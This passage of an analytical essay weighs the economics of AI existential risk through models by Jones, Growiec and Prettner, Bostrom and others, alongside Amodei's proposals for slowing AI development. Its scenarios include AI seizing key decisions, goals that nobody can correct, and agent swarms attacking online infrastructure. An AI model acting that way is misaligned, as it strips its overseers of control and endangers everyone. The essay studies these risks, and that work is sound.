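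If the risk is 2% a year, the stopping point is 5. People are already past it, so they should never start rapid AI growth, even with a γ of 1. Jones made up both risk figures to illustrate the model. Nobody can currently tell a 1% annual risk from a 2% one, yet that difference could determine whether a person wants 40 years of rapid AI growth or none.

Jones's more detailed version is closer to the worked example. In it, society faces the whole risk when it adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves. The table gives the highest risk that he finds worth taking in each case.

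| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Most of these limits are lower than those in the worked example, for two reasons. People in this version would get steadily richer without AI, so AI adds less. At a γ of 2, that alone cuts the limit for infinite consumption from 14% to 7%. Jones also gives less weight to later years than to earlier ones, so doubling life expectancy doesn't double the value of a life. Even so, at a γ of 2 or 3, longer life accounts for nearly all of the risk worth taking.

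Jones assumes that the gains begin immediately, but some of his later work suggests they won't. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that growth depends on a chain of tasks and that the weakest links hold back the rest, so AI has to automate the vast majority of them before growth can rise sharply. The weak links may also make the dangers arrive sooner, since breaking just one, such as by hacking the financial system, can do enormous damage. If 10% growth began twenty years after the risk instead of immediately, the break-even risk would fall from the 4.9% in the table to a little over 2%.

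### A risk worth taking may still be worth reducing

A 1% risk is below every limit in Jones's table, so by that test society should go ahead, but reducing the risk could still be worthwhile. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that advanced AI will arrive and asks how much it would be worth paying to make it safer.

He again starts by valuing a life at $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American's share of a year's GDP. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when it faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

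How much society should spend on safety depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction, which people will face once, in ten years' time. He also assumes that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75%. Even with this low return, the best policy in his model is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones counts only the interests of people alive today in this calculation and sets γ to 2.

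Jones then ran the model ten million times, varying the initial risk from 0% to 2% and the share of it that spending could remove from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, mainly those where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. For example, if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1% and his other main assumptions were unchanged, the best level would be zero.

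The effectiveness of spending is the least certain number here. Economists have decades of evidence on what people will pay to avoid a risk of death, but nobody has comparable evidence on how much each billion dollars of alignment research reduces the chance of extinction. The range Jones used for this effect is a guess, and the average of 8.1% depends on it. His more modest claim, from slides in August 2025, is more robust. He called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion a year, about a third of one per cent of American GDP.

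### Growiec and Prettner's much lower limit

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, economists in Warsaw and Vienna, ask the same question in *The Economics of p(doom)* and arrive at a far more cautious answer. They use "transformative AI" in a narrow sense, for machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, and they break the path to disaster into four probabilities:

- *p*₁, that such AI arrives;
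- *p*₂, that it then takes over the most important decisions;
- *p*₃, that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start;
- *p*₄, that its goals are good at first, but nobody can correct them when circumstances change.

Together these give P(doom):

P(doom) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × [*p*₃ + (1 − *p*₃) × *p*₄].

Someone who puts every step at 50% gets a 19% chance of doom. Someone who is sure that the AI will arrive, gives it a 30% chance of taking over, and puts *p*₃ at 30% and *p*₄ at 50% gets 20%. Their chances of doom are nearly the same, but the second person gives the best outcome a 10.5% chance, compared with 6% for the first.

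In the best outcome, which Growiec and Prettner call "cornucopia", the AI takes over, shares human goals and remains correctable, and the economy grows by perhaps 30% a year. They think growth that fast requires an AI takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The gain in their calculation is therefore permanent rule by a benevolent AI. People who regard that as captivity, as some critics of a "handover" do, would accept even less risk than Growiec and Prettner calculate.

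For their main results, they assume that consumption would grow by 1.75% a year without AI and 30% with it, that society discounts the future by 3% a year, and that γ (which they write as θ) is 1.5. Under these assumptions, society should go ahead with AI only if the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everybody at once is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain but comes later, the gains are worth having only if people would survive at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger keeps rising as the economy grows, because the AI ignores the side effects of growth, society should never go ahead.

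These limits depend heavily on γ. At a γ of 1, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction rises from 0.28% to 45%, while at 2 it falls to about 0.001%. Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even at a γ of 1, people would give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to eliminate a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. That is probably true, but the amount people would pay for complete safety is not the amount worth spending on research that might achieve very little. Their model, unlike Jones's, doesn't account for this difference.

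Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28% looks surprisingly low, given that Jones finds limits of several per cent with a higher γ, which ought to make people more cautious. Most of the gap comes from the value placed on being alive. Growiec and Prettner assume that life is worth nothing at bare subsistence and improves as consumption rises. Their published results fit only if people now consume roughly 47,000 times the subsistence level, which for an average American would put subsistence at about a dollar a year. With a γ of 1.5, that ratio makes a year of life worth about 430 years' consumption, whereas the official American figures imply about six. Using six and keeping all their other assumptions raises the acceptable risk to about 16%, more than fifty times their figure.

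The 16% isn't necessarily right, because governments' valuations of life come from the small risks people accept for themselves, and nobody knows whether they apply to the end of humanity. But the 0.28% shouldn't be quoted as what standard economics implies about AI, since it depends on a valuation of life far outside the range governments use.

Growiec and Prettner raise another doubt about their own results. In their model, as in Jones's, one number, γ, determines both how people spread their consumption over time and how willing they are to risk extinction. Economists have estimated γ from ordinary economic choices, such as how much people save. But a careful saver might accept a risk of extinction that someone who spends every pay cheque would refuse. More complicated models can separate the two attitudes, but researchers would then have to measure the attitude to extinction directly.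 Growiec and Prettner describe this as uncharted territory and ask readers to treat their results with caution.

### Catastrophes other than extinction

The formula so far has only one kind of disaster, and it has a value of 0. People might instead survive under the permanent control of an AI system, and their lives might be tolerable or so bad that they would rather be dead. The formula can include such cases if V(catastrophe) stands for the value of whatever happens:

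*p** = [V(AI) − V(no AI)] / [V(AI) − V(catastrophe)].

For the tenfold rise in consumption with a γ of 2, the break-even risk was 13%. It rises to 23% if the catastrophe is a comfortable captivity worth 3, half as much as life today. It falls to 7% if the catastrophe is as bad as present life is good, at −6, and to 1.3% at −60, which might stand for lasting torment.

The method can accommodate fates worse than death, but it needs a value for them. People's choices about jobs and safety equipment provide some evidence about how they value their lives, but nobody has ever had to choose between extinction and permanent rule by a machine. Any value assigned to such a fate is therefore a moral judgement. The formula is still useful for showing how much the answer depends on that judgement.

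### People who are not yet born

Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. In the simplest case, where every future person would gain from AI in the same proportion as people alive now, counting those generations does not call for more caution. It multiplies both V(AI) and V(no AI) by the same factor, so the break-even risk stays the same.

It does make a difference if future people would get most of the benefits anyway. Suppose that medicine and the economy would eventually achieve everything AI promises, only too late for people now alive. Without AI, each present person's life is worth 6 and each future person's 13.8, while with AI everybody's is worth 13.8. If future people together count for ten times as much as present people, then

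V(no AI) = 6 + 10 × 13.8 = 144

V(AI) = 13.8 + 10 × 13.8 = 151.8

and the break-even risk is about 5%. For present people alone it was 57%. An optimist who cares about the distant future therefore has to argue that AI is the only way to get there, or at least that doing without it carries serious dangers of its own.

When Jones lowers the rate at which he discounts the future, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption at a γ of 2 falls from 7% to 3%. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change surprisingly raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%. This is because he assumes that the death rate would never improve without AI, so every later generation owes its longer life to AI. The population in his model also grows faster forever, because fewer people die while the birth rate stays the same. In a simpler model with a fixed number of births, he finds that doubling life expectancy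 still justifies a risk of up to 50%. Neither the 91% nor the 50% would hold if ordinary medical research could halve the death rate a century later.

Jones also acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces the same danger in both cases. Many people feel that the chance of extinction is far worse, since survivors of a partial loss can rebuild and have children. Growiec and Prettner cite an evolutionary argument for this intuition, that a lineage can recover from scattered deaths but not from the death of every member. If the intuition is right, Jones's limits on acceptable risk are too high.

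### People who never agreed to the risk

An expected-value calculation adds up gains and losses but doesn't account for whether the people at risk agreed to it. A surgeon may think an operation is well worth a 5% risk of death, but still needs the patient's permission. Nobody has asked the world's eight billion people to accept the risk from AI, and most of them have no say in what a handful of companies build.

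The standard cost–benefit reply to complaints of this kind, that the winners could compensate the losers if the total gain is large enough, fails here because extinction leaves nobody to pay or receive compensation. A better reply is that refusing to build AI also imposes a risk without consent. A patient with an incurable cancer might well prefer a 10% chance of extinction to certain death, and a ban would override that preference. Since no policy could win everybody's agreement, the most people can reasonably demand is a fair way of deciding.

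Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and heads of AI companies to decide how much risk to accept. Judging from these people's public statements and careers, they consider them exceptionally willing to risk catastrophe, and add that competition may push them into gambles they would otherwise avoid. Jones wondered in his slides whether entrepreneurs were "not very risk averse", which would put them near a γ of 1, where a one-in-three chance of extinction can look acceptable. Neither suggestion is based on measurements of the leaders' preferences. But even if the leaders aren't reckless, others may have good reason to object to their choices. If a company head with a γ of 1 accepts a 25% risk in return for a tenfold gain, someone with a γ of 2 has good reason to object, even if the two agree on every fact.

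### Not knowing the probability

Nobody can calculate the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. Bengio and colleagues argue that people should therefore follow the precautionary principle, which means carefully assessing a risk before taking it when the harm would be extreme and its likelihood is unknown. They point out that scientists have applied the principle to research that makes viruses more dangerous and to proposals for altering the climate.

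A defender of expected value would answer that someone who is uncertain about a probability can average over the possible values. Suppose a person thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 25%. The overall risk is then 13%, which is the break-even risk for a tenfold gain at a γ of 2, so it makes no difference whether this person goes ahead.

But this answer leaves out the value of finding out more. If research could reveal the true figure first, the person would go ahead at 1% and refuse at 25%, and the expected value would be

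0.5 × (0.99 × 6.9) + 0.5 × 6 = 6.42.

That is 7% more than the 6 from deciding now, whichever option is chosen. So expected value, properly applied, supports much of what Bengio and colleagues want, as long as the research can succeed and waiting for it doesn't lose too much.

A strict precautionary principle, which would forbid anything that might end in disaster, is hard to apply to AI because doing without AI might end in disaster too. If a world without AI had a 5% chance of extinction, say from engineered pandemics, and AI would remove it, the break-even risk in the same example would rise from 13% to 17%. Growiec and Prettner think that the dangers AI could remove are tiny compared with those it would add, and they note that it could also make pandemics and nuclear war more likely. Bengio and colleagues don't apply the principle strictly, since they would still build their Scientist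 AI. If it could deliver most of the benefits, riskier kinds of AI should be compared with it rather than with having no AI. At a γ of 2, for instance, a safe system that made people five times richer would raise well-being to 6.8. Using a riskier kind to make them ten times richer instead would then justify a risk of only 1.4%.

### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Critics of expected value also complain that a large enough number can outweigh every other consideration. If the future could contain ten thousand trillion people, then cutting the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves ten million lives on average. By that arithmetic, a government should perhaps let a real famine continue to fund a project that would almost certainly fail to prevent extinction.

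Optimists can misuse the same arithmetic. If γ is 1, infinite consumption justifies any risk of extinction below 100%, so a developer could defend a 99% chance of killing everybody by promising a rich enough future. Jones calls this result unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a γ above 1, which puts a ceiling on each person's well-being and so limits the risk that any amount of wealth can justify. That ceiling doesn't limit the number of people, however, so it doesn't resolve the critic's worry about trillions of future lives.

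The critic's complaint is weaker in the case of AI than it first seems, because leaders and many researchers give probabilities far higher than one in a billion, and it is normal to take a 5% chance of dying seriously. The argument also doesn't depend on future generations, since Jones's case for spending 15.8% of GDP counts only people alive today and assumes a 1% risk. The complaint does apply to someone who thinks the risk is one in a million and still wants to stop AI for the sake of people in the distant future.

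A rule that avoids this difficulty by ignoring any probability below some threshold is easy to exploit. If the threshold were 0.1%, a developer could divide a project with a 5% risk into a hundred steps of about 0.05% each, and someone following the rule would accept every step. Expected value doesn't have this flaw, because the small risks add up to the same total however the developer divides the project.

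Its defenders used to appeal to the long run as well. Someone who takes thousands of small gambles, as an insurer does, will almost certainly come out ahead by choosing those with the highest expected value. This argument doesn't apply to extinction, which can happen only once. The more general defence comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions must act as if they were maximising the expected value of something. One condition is that a person who prefers A to B must also prefer a 10% chance of A to a 10% chance of B, if everything else is the same.

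Some philosophers reject one or more of the conditions. A person who would never accept any chance of extinction, however small, for any benefit violates one of them, and may not see that as a problem. For people who accept the conditions, the theorem is a good reason to compare gambles by expected value, but they can still choose what to maximise. Someone with a γ of 1 who accepts a 20% risk for a tenfold gain and someone with a γ of 3 who refuses it can both be consistent.

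## What waiting costs and what it buys

The break-even risk compares building powerful AI with never building it, but few people in this dispute want it never to be built. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a ban of unlimited duration, seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay. Most of the practical disagreement is therefore about when to build it and how carefully.

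### The price of one year

About 60 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that AI, once it arrived, would prevent all of those deaths. Waiting a year would then cost 60 million lives. If safety research during that year lowered the chance of extinction by *x*, it would save *x* × 8.2 billion lives on average. The two are equal when

*x* = 60 million / 8.2 billion ≈ 0.7 percentage points.

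If we count only people now alive, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 10% to 9%, but not if it cut the risk only to 9.5%.

This probably overstates the harm of delay. AI will not prevent every death, and if it prevented half of them, the break-even figure would halve. Also, most people who die in a given year are old. If AI cured their diseases without stopping ageing, each might gain about 10 years, whereas the average person would lose about 40 years to extinction. Measured in years of life, the cut in risk needed to break even falls to less than 0.2 percentage points.

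Delaying AI by a year might delay cures by less than a year. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulators, and he expects the number of AI-designed drugs to overwhelm the system unless governments reform it. If governments spent the extra year on that reform, patients would lose less from the delay. Researchers could also keep using the AI they already have. But the calculation counts only deaths, so it leaves out the pain and poverty that AI might relieve a year sooner.

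### Adding future generations

A year's delay does little harm to future generations, because their better world starts a year later, whereas extinction would prevent them from existing at all. If future generations count for ten times as much as people now alive, the cut in extinction risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.7 points to less than 0.07.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) applied this reasoning to settling space. He estimated that the cluster of galaxies around ours has about ten trillion stars, each able to support ten billion people, so delaying settlement by one second forgoes more than ten trillion possible lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of settlement by only years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is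 ten million years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least that long.

In practice, waiting has to achieve more than this, because other dangers continue in the meantime. If engineered pandemics and nuclear war carried a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, and safe AI would remove it, then a year's delay would lower the total risk only if it cut the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the danger from AI is high compared with all the others combined, and tends to raise it otherwise.

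Bostrom added in 2003 that people who care only about those now alive should put more weight on speed, because they must balance the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty of dying of old age. He quantifies this tradeoff in his 2026 paper.

### Bostrom's best time to launch

Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If AI kept everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once would therefore raise life expectancy if the risk of it killing everyone were below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

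The 97% treats 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40, and it leaves out the option of waiting. Bostrom doubts the first assumption himself, since few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. He then drops the second. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before AI, *m*₁ the rate afterwards, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. His formula implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

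*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*).

After that, ordinary deaths during any further wait would outweigh the extra safety. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these as some of the best waiting times:

| Yearly cut in the risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of it | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% of it | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
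| 50% of it | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% of it | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and a short wait is enough if it is very fast.

These waits are too short because Bostrom assumes a constant death rate before AI of 2.5% a year, which gives people another 40 years of life on average. But most people now alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.76% of the population, so the death rate in his model is more than three times the real rate in the near future.

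Correcting the death rate makes a large difference in the middle of the table. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, his death rate gives a wait of eight months and a launch at a risk of 19%. The real rate gives a wait of roughly eleven years, or slightly less because the death rate will rise as today's population ages, and a launch at a risk of about 6%. The correction matters less if life after AI is twice as good and people discount the future by 3% a year, because they then have another reason to hurry. The best wait then rises from nothing to nearly two and a half years.

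Bostrom also considers when a pause would help most. Before AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself, so he assumes the risk would then fall at 70% a year for 3.6 months, at 25% a year for the next year, and slowly after that. He advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means hurrying towards AGI, then pausing briefly before putting it to full use. If AGI existed today with a 5% risk, the best pause would be 3.6 months, and with a 20% risk it would be 1.3 years. Those are the points at which he assumed the two fast phases would end, so the results mostly reflect his guesses about research. He makes a stronger case for basing the launch date on safety tests. Developers who launch soon if a system keeps passing, and wait if it keeps failing, do better than developers who fix a date in advance.

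The best date also differs from person to person. Like Jones, Bostrom thinks the poor have more reason than the rich to gamble on AI. He adds that the old and the sick should generally want it sooner too, because they have less time to wait.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, which Bostrom's own earlier work made famous as a moral concern, and what people want besides long and pleasant lives. Bostrom says that he is examining only one perspective and that his analysis does not by itself support any policy, but Häggström worries that policymakers will treat it as if it did. Bostrom's paper did reach people who make these decisions. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised it in *Import AI 445* (2026) under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it".

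### When faster growth is safer

Bostrom's table treats a year of waiting as a loss mainly because people die of ordinary causes. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) that slow progress could also make extinction itself more likely. They argue that faster growth in all technologies at once usually lowers the total risk, because it shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous stage and makes people richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. In the abstract of their 2025 version, which Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025) reproduces, they criticise earlier models for assuming that standing still is perfectly safe.

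The argument for faster progress works for dangers that last throughout a stage of technological development. Suppose a world with engineered viruses but no good defence against them has a 0.1% risk of extinction each year. If developing the defence takes 50 years, the total risk is about 5%. If progress is twice as fast, the defence takes 25 years and the total risk is about 2.5%.

Other dangers come from taking a step, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Suppose the same world must take ten such steps, each with a 1% risk. Together they carry a risk of nearly 10%, however quickly they follow one another. But if hurrying doubles the risk of each step, the total rises to about 18%, an increase that outweighs the 2.5 points saved on viruses. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this limit in a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes, writing that faster growth raises this kind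 of risk if the danger increases more than in proportion to the pace of experiments. They add that the safest growth rate is still above zero as long as waiting carries any risk.

Their argument is therefore weak support for racing to build AI. It concerns growth across all technologies, whereas a race speeds up the dangerous one in particular. A government could slow the most capable AI and speed up vaccines, and both changes might lower the risk. The researcher Carl Shulman raised another problem with Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in a comment quoted beneath the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The model assumes that the whole world sets safety policy together, so it leaves out rivalry, which might prevent even a rich world from being careful.

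### Amodei's case for slowing down

In June 2026, Amodei wanted governments to regulate AI models much as they regulate aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to block dangerous releases. He thought it was too early for anything stricter. By September he had decided that companies must also slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He called his goal "pacing the frontier" and linked to an open letter that employees of AI companies had published in July.

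He thinks the pause that the 2023 letter called for would have made little sense, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of alignment research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

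Amodei's reasoning resembles Bostrom's advice to pause late. Bostrom adds that pausing too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause again. But governments need time too. Amodei complained in June that they were at least a year behind the technology, and a six-month pause in 2023 might have helped them even if researchers had learned nothing from it.

By the calculation above, two years of delay would harm people now alive by at most as much as a 1.5 percentage point increase in the risk of extinction. If that risk were 10%, two years of research would have to bring it below 8.5% to outweigh that harm. A great reduction would easily do so, but it is uncertain whether research would achieve one. Amodei offers an informed opinion on that but no measurement.

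In his second essay, two months later, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build it first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi asks how much each reason matters. If Amodei would welcome a pause that also bound China, he objects only to pausing alone; if not, he is relying on the other two reasons.

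### Fourteen days

Amodei's most concrete proposal in November was a waiting period. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This would give people time to study each model before using it to build the next. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day version. Safety research is exempt, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

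Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait barely worth discussing. If six more generations of Claude separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, he argues, the policy would delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days, and only if no other progress happens during the waiting periods. He compares Amodei to a man driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h who offers to slow to 85, when he ought to stop the car.

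Häggström's arithmetic is more favorable to the law that Amodei wants. Six periods of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, roughly the "extra year or two" of the September essay. Bostrom's assumptions also favor the law. If research on a new model cut its risk at a rate of 70% a year, 14 days would lower a 20% risk to about 19%, and 90 days to about 15%. Anthropic's policy is useful mainly as a trial of the rule, which is how Amodei presents it.

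Häggström wants Anthropic to stop completely, whatever its competitors do, because anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it. But if Anthropic stopped alone, the delay might be little more than the 84 days he derides. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Another company would probably reach the same point a few months later. Häggström's side in this debate calls its policy "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", and the policy's effect would depend almost entirely on raising awareness. If a leading company gave up its business because it thought the work too dangerous, governments might act, or they might conclude that the company had lost the race.

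### If rivals would build it anyway

Companies often answer calls to stop by saying that somebody worse would build the same thing. This can be a good argument. Suppose a careful company would run a 10% risk of catastrophe and a careless one 30%. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 30%, but if it joins and has an even chance of building the technology first, the risk falls to 20%.

That result depends on three assumptions. The careless company must be able to succeed about as soon without competition. The careful company must actually be safer, which most companies probably believe about themselves. And its entry must not make everyone hurry. If competition raised the two risks to 20% and 40%, the average would be back at 30%, and the careful company would have started a race without lowering the risk.

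Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up, but he thinks Anthropic makes up for this by setting an example. When people turn down other companies to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies which of its safety practices persuaded them, and he says the companies then become much more interested in the practice. Good practices could plausibly spread this way, though the evidence is his own account. It also works best for practices that require little sacrifice, unlike slowing down.

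Whether verification could end a race depends on what the competitors want. Suppose two companies each value the result at 80 if both slow down, 40 if both race, and 20 if they slow down alone. If racing alone is worth 60, because a catastrophe would hit the winner too, each company would prefer to slow down if it were sure the other would. They race only out of distrust, so inspectors they both trusted would solve the problem. But if racing alone is worth 100, each company will race even when it knows the other has slowed down. Inspectors could still detect this, but preventing it would also take a penalty worth more than 20.

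Some of the inspection is feasible. Amodei's September plan would place outside evaluators inside each company, with the same access as employees, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this, though thezvi reports that neither has given the full access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Scientific American reported that Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* proposed a way for countries to coordinate a slowdown or pause, and that the company cited treaties on intermediate-range missiles as a loose model. Inspectors can count missiles, but a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors check that the biggest AI centres are idle. Checking that a centre is idle is much easier than checking that it is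 working slowly, so a short, complete stop might be easier to enforce than the speed limit Amodei prefers.

American companies could slow down together by a few months and stay ahead even if China did not slow down. Amodei puts their lead over Chinese models at 6 to 12 months at most, according to Freedom Bunker. The companies could not take the full year or two that he wants unless China slowed down too or their lead grew. This is one reason he also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips.

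### Why Zuckerberg, Washington and Beijing refused

Zuckerberg rejects a coordinated slowdown because he thinks each laboratory already has the motive and means to train safely at its own pace. If he were right, a company could slow down without waiting for its rivals to promise the same. Amodei's conduct is some evidence against this view. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" in so close a race, but he will not adopt the longer waiting periods unless competitors have to do the same.

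President Trump refused because he sees AI as a winner-take-all race. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said, as quoted by the blogger Alberto. In the example of the two companies above, he values racing alone at 100. This belief makes sense if the winner can control the system it builds. If Amodei is right about the danger, a country could win the race and lose control of its system, which would make the victory worth very little.

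China's state-run *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", according to Alberto. The suspicion has some basis. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States withholds the chips that would help it catch up, and he says authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first. A Chinese official could believe everything he writes about the danger and still think the plan is a bad deal for China. The two governments have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't require either of them to slow down.

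Amodei's proposals also have opponents at home. Some distrust the regulator more than the companies. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei had spent pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who would control it, and that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect them from newcomers. Others think Amodei asks for too little. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. A permanent ban would give up the cures along with the danger, so the calculation that opened this section doesn't apply to it. The comparison is again between AI and no AI, and even Bostrom's most cautious readers may disagree with Casar on that question.

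## Why some expect society to muddle through

No ban on superintelligence or agreed slowdown is in force, so companies keep building more capable AI while governments work out how to respond. Some people still expect an acceptable outcome because, like Ruth, the imaginary company head who thought a delay would achieve nothing, they believe that mistakes with AI will become visible early and that people will correct them.

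### Policy by small steps

The classic defence of this approach is about government policy, not AI. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"*, the American political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) imagined an official who has to make policy on inflation. The official could list everything the public values, such as full employment and the safety of small savings, decide how much each is worth, compare every possible policy, even abolishing markets, and choose the best. Nobody has the time or knowledge to do this properly. The official could instead aim mainly for steady prices, consider a few other goals, and ignore the rest for now.

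Lindblom called the first approach the root method and the second the branch method. *Muddling Through*, a page of University of Utah course notes, explains that an official who follows the branch method works out the goals while comparing policies instead of settling them beforehand. Lindblom thought such an official would avoid lasting mistakes for four reasons, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Policy is not made once and for all* (2020). Officials learn from past steps what similar steps will do. Small steps don't require predictions that nobody can make. Officials can use each step to test the predictions behind the previous one, and they can often correct an error quickly.

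These reasons are much weaker if the next step doesn't resemble the last. A developer may need only somewhat more computing power for a new AI model than for its predecessor. But the change for everyone else is large if the new model can do something no earlier model could, such as break into another company's computers.

Governments are also worse at adjusting policy in small steps than Lindblom might have hoped. Acquisition Talk, a blog about military purchasing, criticises the American defence department for fixing a weapon's requirements, costs and maintenance plan before full development begins. Officials tend not to reopen those decisions because doing so makes them look incompetent. An AI regulator that worked this way would leave its mistakes uncorrected even after noticing them.

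### The six premises

To apply Lindblom's reasoning to AI, an optimist needs six premises:

1. Harms from AI first appear in small forms.
2. People notice them.
3. People trace them to their cause.
4. People can fix the cause.
5. People fix it faster than the harm grows.
6. No early mistake is irreversible.

Society can survive an occasional failure of the first five. The sixth has to hold every time.

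Gates made the most familiar version of the argument in his July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable*. He pointed out that people responded to the first car crash by introducing speed limits, safety standards and driving licences, not by banning cars. He expected people to learn to doubt fake videos, as they had learned to doubt emails from Nigerian princes, and AI to help detect the fakes. He also opposed a temporary halt to AI development because criminals would not observe it. But he wrote only about risks that were already present or close. He set aside AI that could learn any task and the question of what would happen if its goals conflicted with humanity's, so he never defended the sixth premise for the kind of AI that worries people most.

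In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman expected superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that living through the change would feel manageable. He thought some things would go badly wrong, but that society would learn and adapt quickly. He also wanted developers to solve alignment before making superintelligence cheap and widely available. He therefore relied on gradual correction mostly to deal with AI's effects on society, and much less to prevent a loss of control.

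In 2023, Karnofsky described what he called "success without dignity". He expected companies to ignore good safety measures, evade standards and employ some reckless people. But he argued that most successful ventures look chaotic from close up, and that a mosquito net with holes in it may still prevent malaria. He claimed only a better than 10% chance of avoiding an AI takeover if safety research and concern about the risk hardly grew. He offered this as a reason to work harder, so citing him as evidence that things will probably be fine misreads him.

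### Four researchers who expected a solution by default

In 2019, AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, interviewed four researchers who thought ordinary AI researchers would probably deal with the problem of AI safety as it became pressing. According to a summary by Rohin Shah, one of the four, they all doubted the traditional arguments for catastrophe and thought a sudden jump in AI's abilities unlikely. They also thought the problem would be easier to solve once researchers had more powerful systems to study.

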